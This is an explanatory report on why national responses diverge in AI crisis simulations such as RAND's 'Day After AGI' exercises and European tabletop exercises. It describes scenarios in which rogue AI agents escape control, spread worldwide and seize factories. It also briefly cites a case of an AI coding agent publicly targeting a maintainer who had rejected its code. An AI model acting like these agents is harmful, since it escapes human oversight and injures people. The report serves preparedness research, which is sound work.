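# Why National Responses Are Hard to Predict in Simulations of AI Crises

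## What an AI crisis simulation is and how one runs

An AI crisis simulation is an exercise in which people play decision-makers facing an invented emergency that advanced AI has caused or made worse. Governments, think tanks, universities and AI companies run these exercises to learn what choices leaders would face and what they would wish they had prepared. Many of the emergencies involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks. Some researchers use the term to mean human-level performance at every such task, while others emphasize how quickly a system could reach superhuman ability.

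*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise run by the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. RAND ran it four times over two months from spring 2025, with different people each time. In each session, about a dozen people played the US President's senior security advisers. An expert briefed them on a cyberattack that had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody could tell who was responsible, but the group still had to advise the President. The scenario then jumped ahead a week, and the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories.

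### Discussions, games and experiments

The Robot Insurgency exercise was a tabletop exercise, a guided discussion where nobody moves real forces or touches real systems, usually lasting a few hours. Players receive a scenario, which is a written account of an invented crisis, and discuss what they would do. A run is one group playing through a scenario. Most runs are divided into turns, in which players hear news, discuss it and decide what to do. A facilitator leads the discussion and often plays a part in it.

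In a wargame, the players' decisions change what happens next. RAND Europe defines a game fairly strictly, as several independent decision-makers competing for goals under set rules, in a situation that changes as they act on one another. Someone has to decide what follows from each move, using rules, dice or the facilitator's judgment. Wargamers call this adjudication. But RAND's staff call their AI discussions "exercises" and "games" more or less interchangeably, even when no rival team is playing.

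Intelligence Rising, which academics developed to explore the race to build advanced AI, fits the strict definition better. Four teams typically play governments, such as China and the United States, and companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, using cards and dice, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A full game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that much shorter versions had failed and that people who play online tend to get distracted by email.

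Universities and armed forces also run larger wargames, some lasting days. One of MIT's *Flagship Games* concerned nuclear weapons in a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. It did not involve AI, but it shows how such games can be built. In 2024, the designers worked with the think tank CSIS to add nuclear weapons to an existing game of conventional invasion, and ran the new version 15 times. In two of those runs, 20 experts played the American, Chinese and Japanese military commands.

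Repetition matters even more in an experimental wargame. Researchers start from a hypothesis and have many groups play the same game. They change one condition between groups, such as what the players know about a weapon, to see whether decisions change. Other wargames test a claim without comparing groups. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University had NATO defence attachés play through an Arctic crisis to find out whether an AI system could convincingly stand in for a hostile state. Its report, *Playing the Adversary* (2026), presents the game as an analytic test.

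Organisers choose among these forms according to their purpose. *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* (Schwabe, 1994) divides the uses of games into entertainment, training and research, and cautions that a game can at best help people understand a problem better, not solve it. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) gives Intelligence Rising two purposes, training people who build or regulate AI and exploring possible futures. It matters little to a teacher if next week's class makes different choices. Someone exploring a new problem may welcome the variety, since each group may notice something the last one missed. Variety makes it harder for a researcher to test a hypothesis, because ordinary differences between groups can hide the effect of the condition under study.

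### Inside a "Day After AGI" exercise

RAND built its "Day After AGI" exercises for exploration. Because AGI's effects are so uncertain, Smith and colleagues doubt that the US government can deal with it mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through incidents that force a response, and they want to know what would help when one comes. A run lasts two hours and the players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many kinds of people. The organisers pick 10 to 16 players for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge.

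In the Robot Insurgency runs, the players formed the Principals Committee of the National Security Council. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article on another of RAND's scenarios, describes the committee as the cabinet-level body that advises the President during emergencies. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. RAND asks only for light role-play. A player acting as defence secretary represents the interests and duties of that office but need not imitate anyone who has held it. Some groups in other runs have no official roles and draw on their own expertise.

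The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future. Players assume that technology, politics and foreign relations are much as they are today, except where the scenario differs, and that the country's weak points have not changed. RAND chose the short interval because AI is improving quickly. The short interval also lets players discuss the emergency without first having to imagine a distant world.

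In turn 1, the players receive intelligence reports and public information. A subject-matter expert briefs them and answers questions. The facilitator then leads them through their objectives, the options their fictional staffs have drafted, and the likely consequences, until they have a recommendation for the President. In Robot Insurgency, much of this discussion was about attribution, which means establishing who or what had caused the attack. Players also looked for no-regret options, which are actions worth taking no matter who or what was responsible.

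Turn 2 begins with a second briefing. The crisis has usually grown worse, though sometimes it has only gone in an unexpected direction. RAND's designers write this development beforehand, so every group gets the same news, however well it chose in turn 1. The players discuss what to do now, and at the end the facilitator asks them to look back at their first decisions. In some runs they also "backcast", which means they consider what somebody could have done before the crisis to prevent it or soften its effects.

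Throughout, a notetaker records the main issues in the discussion, the capabilities players want and the playbooks they lack. A playbook is a response plan, written before a crisis, that sets out who does what. The notetaker listens for needs that players imply as well as those they state. Analysts who watched the runs then compare the notes and write an after-action report, an account of what the players did and what the organisers learned. Readers therefore mostly see themes that analysts have drawn out, not a transcript or a tally of decisions. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* explains that, for one set of games in 2025 and 2026, the team used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and then checked the result.

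### Where the method came from

RAND's interest in staging political crises goes back to the 1950s. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of its early political-military games, describes two competing versions of a "Cold War Game" from the middle of that decade. One group tried to turn human behaviour into numbers for the matrices of game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, but could not do so accurately enough to be useful. The version by RAND's social scientists lasted, and universities and the State Department adopted its model.

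The "Day After" method dates from the early 1990s, when the US Air Force sponsored a study of what the spread of nuclear weapons would mean after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes exercises in which more than 200 officials, military officers, analysts and journalists worked through four scenarios, set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. Groups of six to 12 acted as advisers to the President. They began on "the day of" a critical change in the nuclear situation, moved to "the day after" somebody had used a nuclear weapon, then went back months or years to "the day before" to ask which policies might have averted the crisis or limited the damage. Each step ended with a memo to the President. The backcast in RAND's AI exercises closely resembles the "day before" step.

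Millot and colleagues considered other ways of learning what the policy community thought. A literature review would have covered only people who publish. Interviews would have taken too long, and a questionnaire would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were. They also considered a two-sided game, with one team playing the United States and another playing a new nuclear power. This would have given each team an opponent who reacted to its moves, but they decided against it because the games might differ too much for anyone to compare the participants' strategies, and running them would distract the researchers from watching.

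In the early, free-form version of Intelligence Rising, players could attempt almost anything and the facilitator judged the outcome, sometimes with a random number generator. Avin and colleagues found that the sessions covered a wide range of futures but that patterns in them were hard to find. They then built a version with fixed roles and rules for research and development, partly to make patterns easier to see.

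The researchers in the 1993 study claimed to have found the main schools of thought in Washington, but did not claim statistical relevance. RAND later applied the method to subjects other than nuclear weapons. For *Strategic Information Warfare*, its researchers led senior security officials and people from the telecommunications and information industries through an invented crisis involving attacks on information systems, a subject fairly close to that of the AI exercises.

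### From a few workshops to hundreds of runs

Role-playing about AI crises is about a decade old. Avin and colleagues reported two years of development and more than 30 events by early 2020, with three to 70 participants each, which puts the beginnings of Intelligence Rising around 2017 or 2018. Axios dates the project from 2019. In *AI 2027*, a later forecast published by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues say that more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people informed their account of how AI might develop.

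The US government held its first AI tabletop exercise with private companies in June 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, organised the exercise. According to CISA, more than 50 specialists spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, working through a security incident involving an AI-enabled system. The FBI, the National Security Agency, OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services sent people.

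The exercise was more modest than RAND's scenarios. Participants practiced sharing information about a cyber incident rather than advising a President about machines taking over factories. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reported that, according to Clayton Romans of CISA, the exercise helped the agency work out whom to contact at the companies and helped the companies work out whom to contact in government. At a second exercise, AI companies and infrastructure operators tried out a draft playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA then published a finished version, with guidance for companies on voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents.

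RAND's programme grew much faster. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), its first after-action report on the AGI exercises, appeared in October 2025. That month RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the past year and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total at "hundreds" of simulations by 2026.

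Reports from 2026 give firmer figures for parts of that total. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs of a scenario about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games about loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct, restrain or stop an AI system. The report on economic and societal impacts, published by mid-November 2026, also draws on 26 games, the last of them held in May. Adding these figures together would probably count some games twice, because the "Business and Civil Society" scenario appears in both sets of 26.

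Other institutions also run crisis simulations. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in which officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members facing criminals who exploit a government-backed AI model. AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are reportedly working through cases in which a rogue AI damages banking, communications or utilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises and said the company does not treat the scenarios as inevitable.

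### Four senses of "unpredictable"

People who say the responses in these exercises are unpredictable may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

"Hard to predict" may mean that groups given the same scenario choose differently. To see this, organisers need repeated runs that are reasonably alike. RAND's four runs of Robot Insurgency were alike only up to a point. The team made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action along the way, and the players differed considerably: one group consisted entirely of current or former government people, while another had a single government staffer among 11 analysts. In a RAND Europe game on AI in health care, players choosing between strict, moderate and minimal regulation usually reached consensus within minutes, according to The Conversation's *How wargaming can help us prepare for modern crises*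 (2025), but two groups could each agree that quickly and still choose different rules.

Or they may mean that players do things the designers did not expect. That claim is only as reliable as the record of what the designers expected. Some designers also ask players to do unlikely things. Avin and colleagues suggested to players of the free-form game that about one in ten of their actions should be something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening, so an odd move in that game may come from a player following that suggestion.

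Players may also depart from plans the government already has. This requires a plan that the players know or have in front of them, as they did when CISA tested its draft playbook. The Robot Insurgency players thought the United States had no plan for rogue AI agents, so they could hardly depart from one.

Finally, real governments may act differently from the people who played them. Only a real emergency can show this, and no government has yet faced one like Robot Insurgency, so the comparison has to rely on other kinds of emergency. Girven says RAND's exercises are meant for preparedness and expressly not for prediction. The light role-play fits that aim. Players represent an office rather than the person who holds it, so a president's actual advisers could act quite differently from the players without showing that the exercise had failed at its purpose.

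## How beliefs about the attacker and the technology split responses

Players in a crisis simulation respond to what they think is happening. In an AI crisis, they may not know who attacked, and they may disagree about what the technology can do even when everyone knows who owns it. RAND's exercises include both kinds of doubt, and Robot Insurgency is mainly about doubt over who attacked.

### Four groups and an unknown attacker

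Fifty people played Robot Insurgency in groups of 11 to 14. Smith and colleagues classify them as principals (senior decision-makers), government staff, or analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
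| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

RAND invited government players from the Pentagon, the State, Treasury and Commerce departments, and the intelligence agencies. Most of the serving officials were civil servants. The former officials included deputy secretaries from more than one administration, and some of the principals played posts they knew firsthand.

In turn 1, RAND did not tell any of the groups who had carried out the attack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Every group discussed who was most likely responsible, and in particular whether China was involved, because the answer changed what they wanted to do.

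If China was behind the attack, players regarded it as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were behind it, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, the United States would need to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agent spread. Players thought they would have to choose one of these responses, since the United States could hardly rush forces toward Taiwan to pre-empt China while asking Beijing for close help against an AI.

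Of the three suspects, only China affects the hardest choice, whether to call Beijing, because a group that suspected China would have found the call much harder to make. Washington wants China's help against either terrorists or a rogue AI, so a group that could not tell those two apart could still have called.

The categories also overlap. RAND wrote the scenario to explore attacks both by AI agents acting alone and by agents that a state might control. Players wanted to know who had made or owned the agents, and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. An agent that had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, for example, would not fit any of the three responses very well.

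Players in every group also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. They said that not knowing would sway them toward more aggressive responses and toward preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

Smith and colleagues report these preferences by suspected culprit, not by group. They describe what players would want if China were responsible, but not whether, for example, the second group mobilised while the third called Beijing. Some of the disagreement was between members of the same group. The runs are therefore good evidence that the right response depends on attribution, but weaker evidence that the four groups each sent the President a different recommendation.

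### What the groups agreed on

In turn 2, one game week after weighing the case for confronting China, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. Much of the argument about China then went away, and players in all four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wished the two governments had set up a back channel on rogue AI, so that officials on both sides would already understand the problem and know each other.

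All four groups also wanted to strike back at the AI, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. One group pointed out that an AI this widespread would probably have compromised the telecommunications needed to coordinate any response.

The groups also agreed on shutting down vulnerable machines, and this agreement did not depend on the reveal. In turn 1, every group already asked whether the government could switch off vehicles, robots and control systems on a large scale, and doubted that it could. They wanted a way to shut down the riskiest systems and leave the rest running, which would require cooperation from the companies that make and operate them, including some abroad. This kind of shutdown is a no-regret option, which is probably why players could support it while still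 arguing about China.

Even when players knew that an AI was responsible, they had to guess at its goals because it did not communicate, and they asked for a better understanding of what might motivate such an agent. Two groups discussed what ordinary people should do. Some players thought the danger might justify something like civil defence, with citizens destroying machines that could attack them. Others replied that vigilantes might make the damage worse by wrecking equipment the country needed for its recovery. Neither group reached a consensus on this, but both agreed that the government would need to communicate effectively with the public.

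### How a small difference in belief can reverse a decision

Two groups do not need to disagree much to act in opposite ways. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. The only suspects are China and a rogue AI acting alone. Let *p* be the probability that China attacked, so that 1 − *p* is the probability that the AI did. The group scores the possible outcomes like this:

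| | China attacked | A rogue AI attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | +10 | −30 |
| Cooperate with China | −20 | +20 |

Mobilising against China when an AI is to blame gets the worst score, since it risks war with a country whose help the United States needs. An option's expected value is the average of its scores, with each score weighted by its probability:

- Mobilise: 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30
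- Cooperate: −20*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 − 40*p*

Cooperating and mobilising have equal value when 80*p* = 50, or *p* = 0.625. Below that the group should cooperate, and above it the group should mobilise. Two groups can therefore both think China is the more likely culprit and still respond differently. At *p* = 0.55, cooperating is worth −2 and mobilising −8, so the group asks China for help. At *p* = 0.70, cooperating is worth −8 and mobilising −2, so the group mobilises.

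They may have reached those probabilities from almost the same evidence. A probability of 0.55 means odds of about 1.2 to 1, and 0.70 means about 2.3 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, a group can move from 0.55 to 0.70 on one fairly weak clue, about 1.9 times as likely if China is guilty as if it is not. A player's years of experience with Chinese hacking could have the same effect before the briefing starts.

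All four expected values are negative at these probabilities. Suppose each group can also wait, taking only no-regret measures, and scores that option at zero. Mobilising beats waiting only when *p* is above 0.75, and cooperating beats it only when *p* is below 0.5. Both groups would then wait and appear to agree. But waiting is less attractive if another attack may come tomorrow. Once a group scores waiting below −5, it is never the best choice, and the decision again flips between cooperating and mobilising at 0.625. This fits what RAND's players said, that they expected further attacks to push them into acting.

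The same numbers show why players valued attribution so highly. At *p* = 0.625, a group that must choose between mobilising and cooperating can expect −5. If it first learned who was responsible, it would score +10 in the China case and +20 in the AI case, for an expected score of 13.75. Knowing the culprit is therefore worth 18.75 points, nearly as much as the best outcome in the table. Several participants across the four Robot Insurgency runs wanted the government to invest in faster attribution of AI-enabled attacks.

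Groups can also agree about who attacked and still respond differently. Suppose a third group scores a mistaken mobilisation at −10 instead of −30, perhaps because it expects China to back down. Its threshold falls to 0.5, so it mobilises at *p* = 0.55, even though it has the same view of who attacked as the group that called Beijing.

Smith and colleagues give no probabilities, so we can't tell whether any of the real groups was close to such a threshold. The example shows only that small differences in belief can lead to large differences in behaviour.

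### Doubt about the attacker can slow players down or hurry them

In a set of cyber wargames described in a report carried by The Republic of Agora (2025), the less certain players were that a government was behind an attack, the more slowly and tentatively they responded. Attribution was most uncertain in the game about Russia. One player described the dilemma: "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action." Each debate centered on whether the country was at war.

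Players in RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario were also unsure who had attacked, and many wanted to escalate. RAND ran it six times in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. In the plot, described in *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that automates software engineering, including fixing vulnerabilities in code. The United States begins to lose its years-old access to Chinese networks because somebody is patching vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed.

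Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers crippling disruption just before a major typhoon, which threatens its chip production and communications. Players have inconclusive evidence against Beijing. The attacker could be the Chinese state, an AI that its operators no longer control, or a third party taking advantage of the confusion. RAND later included Cyber Surprise among the five scenarios in its synthesis on loss of control, so its analysts evidently took the AI explanation seriously.

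According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, many players argued for sabotaging the Chinese system, or for exploiting the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Others raised the possibility of acquiring the model through an intelligence operation. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, and some thought this justified risking retaliation.

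These results are less contradictory than they look. Players in Cyber Surprise knew who owned LING MAO but were unsure who had carried out the later attacks, and much of the proposed escalation was aimed at the system itself. Players also believed their chance to act was disappearing, which in the worked example would mean giving waiting a very low score. Doubt about who attacked is a reason to investigate first, but a player who also thinks the rival's technology will soon close off every option has a reason to act before the investigation is finished.

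The players had little information on which to base that second belief. They lacked reliable intelligence about what the Chinese system could do and did not know how far comparable American models had come. A group that thought LING MAO was an impressive repair tool would have interpreted the same briefing very differently from a group that thought it was a decisive weapon.

### What would AGI give the country that built it first?

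The Two Moonshots scenario involves no attack, so players have no culprit to look for. American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, a leading American AI company passes a performance threshold that it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support. RAND ran the scenario six times, and Predd and colleagues describe a disagreement about the technology.

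Much of the discussion concerned first-mover advantage, the idea that whoever builds AGI first gains a lead that latecomers cannot easily close. Players who believed in it wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual processes. Players' beliefs about this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable, including in a crisis. Players debated what specific harm the United States would suffer if China built AGI first, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such a lead would last.

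Players also weighed the danger of falling behind China against the danger AI poses to humanity. Those who worried more about China recommended slowing it down or speeding America up, while those who emphasised safety were prepared to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an entente, or understanding, between the two governments that would serve people's longer-term security. A player can have both fears, and therefore good reasons for opposite policies.

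The definition of AGI mattered because it determined how much time players thought they had. A player who takes AGI to mean human-level performance might see the company's announcement as the start of a long period in which businesses and armed forces learn to use the technology. One who expects AI to climb rapidly past human ability might conclude that the government has only weeks. Even if both fully accepted the company's test results, they would disagree about whether the President has time for an ordinary round of meetings between departments.

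Players did not divide in this way over some recommendations. They often favoured more capital investment and looser energy regulation to relieve AI companies' bottlenecks, and they saw opportunities to give the companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Yet even these measures make more sense to somebody who wants to go faster. A player hoping for an entente with Beijing might ask how China would interpret giving an American AI company classified data.

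Girven writes that even experienced policymakers struggled in Two Moonshots because the technical and geopolitical uncertainties were so entangled. A former official may know a great deal about how Beijing behaves in a crisis but have no good way to check a company's claim about its own model.

RAND has also put the central trade-off into a mathematical model of the race to AGI, in which the decision to accelerate depends on the perceived benefits and risks of moving first. Two governments facing identical odds could therefore choose differently because their advisers estimate those odds differently, just as two groups of players in Two Moonshots disagreed without being given different briefings.

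RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a newer game about when a country might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI programme. One of its research questions is how beliefs about the path and timing of AI development affect players' strategies and their tolerance for risk. So far RAND has offered initial observations and hypotheses from early plays.

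A government could also look for a policy that depends less on who is right about AGI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as it can. They do not offer this as a way to win the race or slow it down. A committed believer in first-mover advantage would probably still object, because they would consider losing the race a strategic disaster.

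### When players disagree about the remedy

In the Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues report disagreements about what AI had changed and what the government should regulate.

One question was whether AI is a "force multiplier" for biological threats, which implies that it makes existing dangers worse, or a "game changer", which implies that it creates a different kind of problem. Another was whether the government would achieve more by restricting AI models or by concentrating on the people and organisations likely to misuse them. The two questions are probably connected. Somebody who thinks AI only helps groups that were already dangerous has a reason to pursue those groups. If AI makes many more people dangerous, watching known groups is not enough,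 and restricting the models looks more sensible.

Players also had to judge where the thresholds for escalation and deterrence lay, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. These judgments depend partly on values, so two people who agreed on every technical point about a model could still differ over how much useful research to sacrifice to keep it out of the wrong hands.

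As in Robot Insurgency, players had an easier time with measures that do not depend on the contested question. They identified better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build, and early warning is useful whether AI has multiplied an old threat or created a new one.

### How much of the split did the designers create?

RAND built some of this disagreement into its exercises. Players who must advise the President without being told who attacked have to guess, and they will not all guess alike. In RAND's summary of turn 1 of Robot Insurgency, the government is considering both military options against the suspected states and shutdowns to contain AI agents, so players probably knew of both options from the start. Smith and colleagues say they chose to "lean into" the risk of losing control of AI.

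Hiding the attacker's identity is not enough to produce incompatible responses, however. Players supported shutdowns and stronger cyberdefences even though they did not know who was responsible. The uncertainty RAND created became a problem only because players thought China, terrorists and an AI each called for a different response. The players also judged for themselves that a mistake about China would be very damaging.

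Turn 2 allows a before-and-after comparison. The same people learned who was responsible, and all four groups came to favour cooperation with China. This is fairly good evidence that doubt about who the attacker was had been causing the disagreement. The comparison is rough, though, because the emergency had also become much worse by then and the players had been talking to one another for some time. Even someone who still suspected Beijing might favour cooperation when an AI is taking over factories around the world.

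Another RAND scenario suggests that hiding the culprit from players was at most slightly unrealistic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven runs in which China exploits American anger about AI, first through an influence campaign and then through physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Although the scenario has a definite culprit, players struggled to decide on attribution and response in time for their decisions to be useful, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. The designers created this ambiguity too, but they did so without leaving the culprit undecided.

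Real attackers have reasons to create the same confusion. According to the report in The Republic of Agora, states and others operate in cyberspace to keep opponents off balance. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a wargame in which an AI agent played China, the agent moved from disrupting American military logistics to corrupting the cargo and demand data that planners relied on. An opponent that instead corrupted the records investigators use to identify an attacker could keep a real national security team in the confusion of turn 1 for a long time.

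A real team could send out investigators and question allies, whereas RAND's players had only a scripted briefing. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs might let players analyse and attribute the attack quickly, which would be a much better test. If groups with that ability still recommended opposite policies, the attacker's hidden identity could not be the whole explanation.

The objection is weaker against Two Moonshots. RAND could have told players who attacked Los Angeles, but not whether AGI gives a lasting first-mover advantage, because nobody knows. The designers chose an ambiguous event, a company's own claim to have reached AGI, and a clearer one might have reduced the players' disagreement. But real officials would face most of the same uncertainty, and even a thorough investigation during the crisis might not remove it.

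RAND's method may still exaggerate how much beliefs matter. Its analysts organise their reports around the judgments that players' recommendations seemed to depend on. Smith and colleagues and Shenk and colleagues both say, in almost the same words, that recommendations "consistently hinged" on these judgments. Analysts who look for such judgments in every run are likely to find them, and might pay less attention to a player who just followed the most senior person in the room.

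Policy preferences could also influence beliefs. A player who already wants to be tough on China may find the evidence against China more convincing, and one who already favours an agreement may be quicker to see a danger to all humanity. In discussion notes, both would appear to have reasoned from their beliefs to a policy. RAND could learn more by asking each player to write down a probability for every suspect before anyone discusses what to do, and comparing those probabilities with the recommendations.

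## What players do when thresholds, authority and information are missing

Even when players agree about who attacked and what the technology can do, they can still be unsure what to do next. Somebody has to judge whether the event is a national emergency, and somebody needs the power to order a response. Officials can usually consult a plan for a flood or a flu outbreak, but players facing an AI crisis mostly had none. They worked out a procedure during the meeting, and two groups doing that have little reason to arrive at the same one.

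### When do cyberattacks become a national crisis?

Senior officials faced this problem in the 2026 exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. They drew on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the risks. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played the cabinet of a country whose government had funded and publicly backed the developer of a powerful AI model called FlowGPT. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks.

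The officials first had to decide whether they had a crisis. Cyberattacks happen every day, and agencies deal with most of them without involving the cabinet. According to Shamir and colleagues, officials debated what pace and scale of AI-enabled attacks would amount to more than a routine operational problem. Nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand, so the officials spent time on this debate that they could have spent responding.

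National agencies also had no baseline assessment of how exposed infrastructure and government systems were to such attacks, so the cabinet couldn't work out which systems to protect first. This probably prolonged the argument about thresholds, since it is hard to judge how serious 500 attacks are without knowing what they might hit.

When no threshold has been set, the timing of government responses can vary more in a slow-growing crisis than in a fast-growing one. In an invented example, a country suffers 50 serious attacks a day, and one minister would declare a crisis at 100 a day while another would wait for 400. If attacks double daily, the first minister acts after one day and the second after three. If they rise by ten a day, the first acts after five days and the second after 35. The gap in the fast crisis is only two days, but the number of daily attacks quadruples in that time.

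AI companies publish their own thresholds, usually capability levels at which they promise extra safeguards. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that these can't replace government thresholds, because they trigger measures only by the developer and already differ too much for outsiders to compare. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking measures that Anthropic can verify. The British government's risk register classes AI as a chronic risk, which leaves only one active route for planning for a sudden AI emergency.

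A government could write its own criteria, but ministers might not accept the results. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests proposed criteria on ten incidents. The criteria gave an "alert" rating to a case in which an AI coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code. They gave an "escalate" rating to a network of more than 280 websites, linked to Russian military intelligence, that planted disinformation in AI training data. They excluded a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user's violent conversations before that user carried out a school shooting. The reasoning is that AI could have helped detect the danger but did not cause it. This distinction is defensible, but a cabinet meeting the day after the shooting might well ignore it.

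### Acting against a company the state has backed

FlowGPT's developer was a national champion, a company that the state supports as a strategic asset. Shamir and colleagues report that acting against its interests meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting the political and economic consequences. To predict the cabinet's response, an observer would have to know how much ministers minded those consequences, as well as how much damage the attacks did. Ministers in the same cabinet might disagree, for example if one had approved the funding and another was responsible for the hospitals under attack. The response would have been easier to guess if FlowGPT had belonged to a foreign company, because ministers would have been more likely to restrict the model as the damage grew.

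A government that funds a developer or buys from it may have leverage to get more information from it. One cabinet might use that leverage to act sooner than it could against a foreign company, while another might hold back to protect its investment. An outsider who knows only that the state has money in the company can't predict which it will do.

In turn 2, a competitor released an open-weight model that was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safety constraints. Anyone could download it and run it on their own machines. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can suspend users or tighten safeguards when a government demands it. Nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded, so the cabinet lost the leverage it had in turn 1.

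The competitor also weakened the case for restricting FlowGPT. A restriction would still hurt the national champion, but it would stop fewer attacks because criminals could switch models. A cabinet about to restrict FlowGPT might now reasonably leave it unrestricted, or even promote it as the safer product. Another might restrict it anyway, to look consistent when it asked allies to act against the competitor.

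The officials' proposals for protecting critical infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on critical systems. They also discussed whether to keep threat intelligence within small groups of trusted allies or share it widely, even with potential adversaries.

These issues dominated the discussion in Germany, the Netherlands and France, so the gaps are not unique to one country's administration. It is harder to judge whether the three countries would fill them differently, because each had only one session, and a contrast between Berlin and Paris could simply reflect the different people taking part. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* gives some reason to expect real differences. It describes awareness of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, as uneven across European governments, and a cabinet that understands the technology poorly will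 probably improvise differently from one that understands it well.

### Who has the authority to respond?

American players struggled with questions of authority in the seven games covered by RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*. RAND ran the games between June 2025 and April 2026. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the Principals Committee during a simulated Chinese campaign to exploit American anger about AI.

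Players had difficulty partly because the campaign crossed the usual lines of responsibility. Local police normally handle a protest outside a data centre, while federal agencies handle a foreign influence campaign. Players facing both at once struggled to reach decisions in time. RAND recommends clarifying who has authority over foreign influence campaigns of this kind and naming a lead for those that cross jurisdictions. Without a lead, one group might treat the unrest as a policing problem and another as an attack by China, even if both interpreted the evidence the same way.

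State and local officials may be the first to face such a campaign, and RAND warns that they might have to respond without clear communication from federal agencies or an understanding of the AI systems involved. But everyone in these games played a federal official, so the warning reflects what people in federal roles expect to go wrong. Real governors could add to the variety of responses, since one might send the National Guard to protect a data centre while another waited for federal advice.

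The conventional diplomatic, economic and cyber responses that players did have seemed too weak or too slow for a campaign that changed so quickly. Players also found that China's messages worked because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were especially convincing. An improvised public rebuttal is therefore risky, because the audience would not trust its source. The officials in the European exercises found specific, practical information for the most exposed people and organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence.

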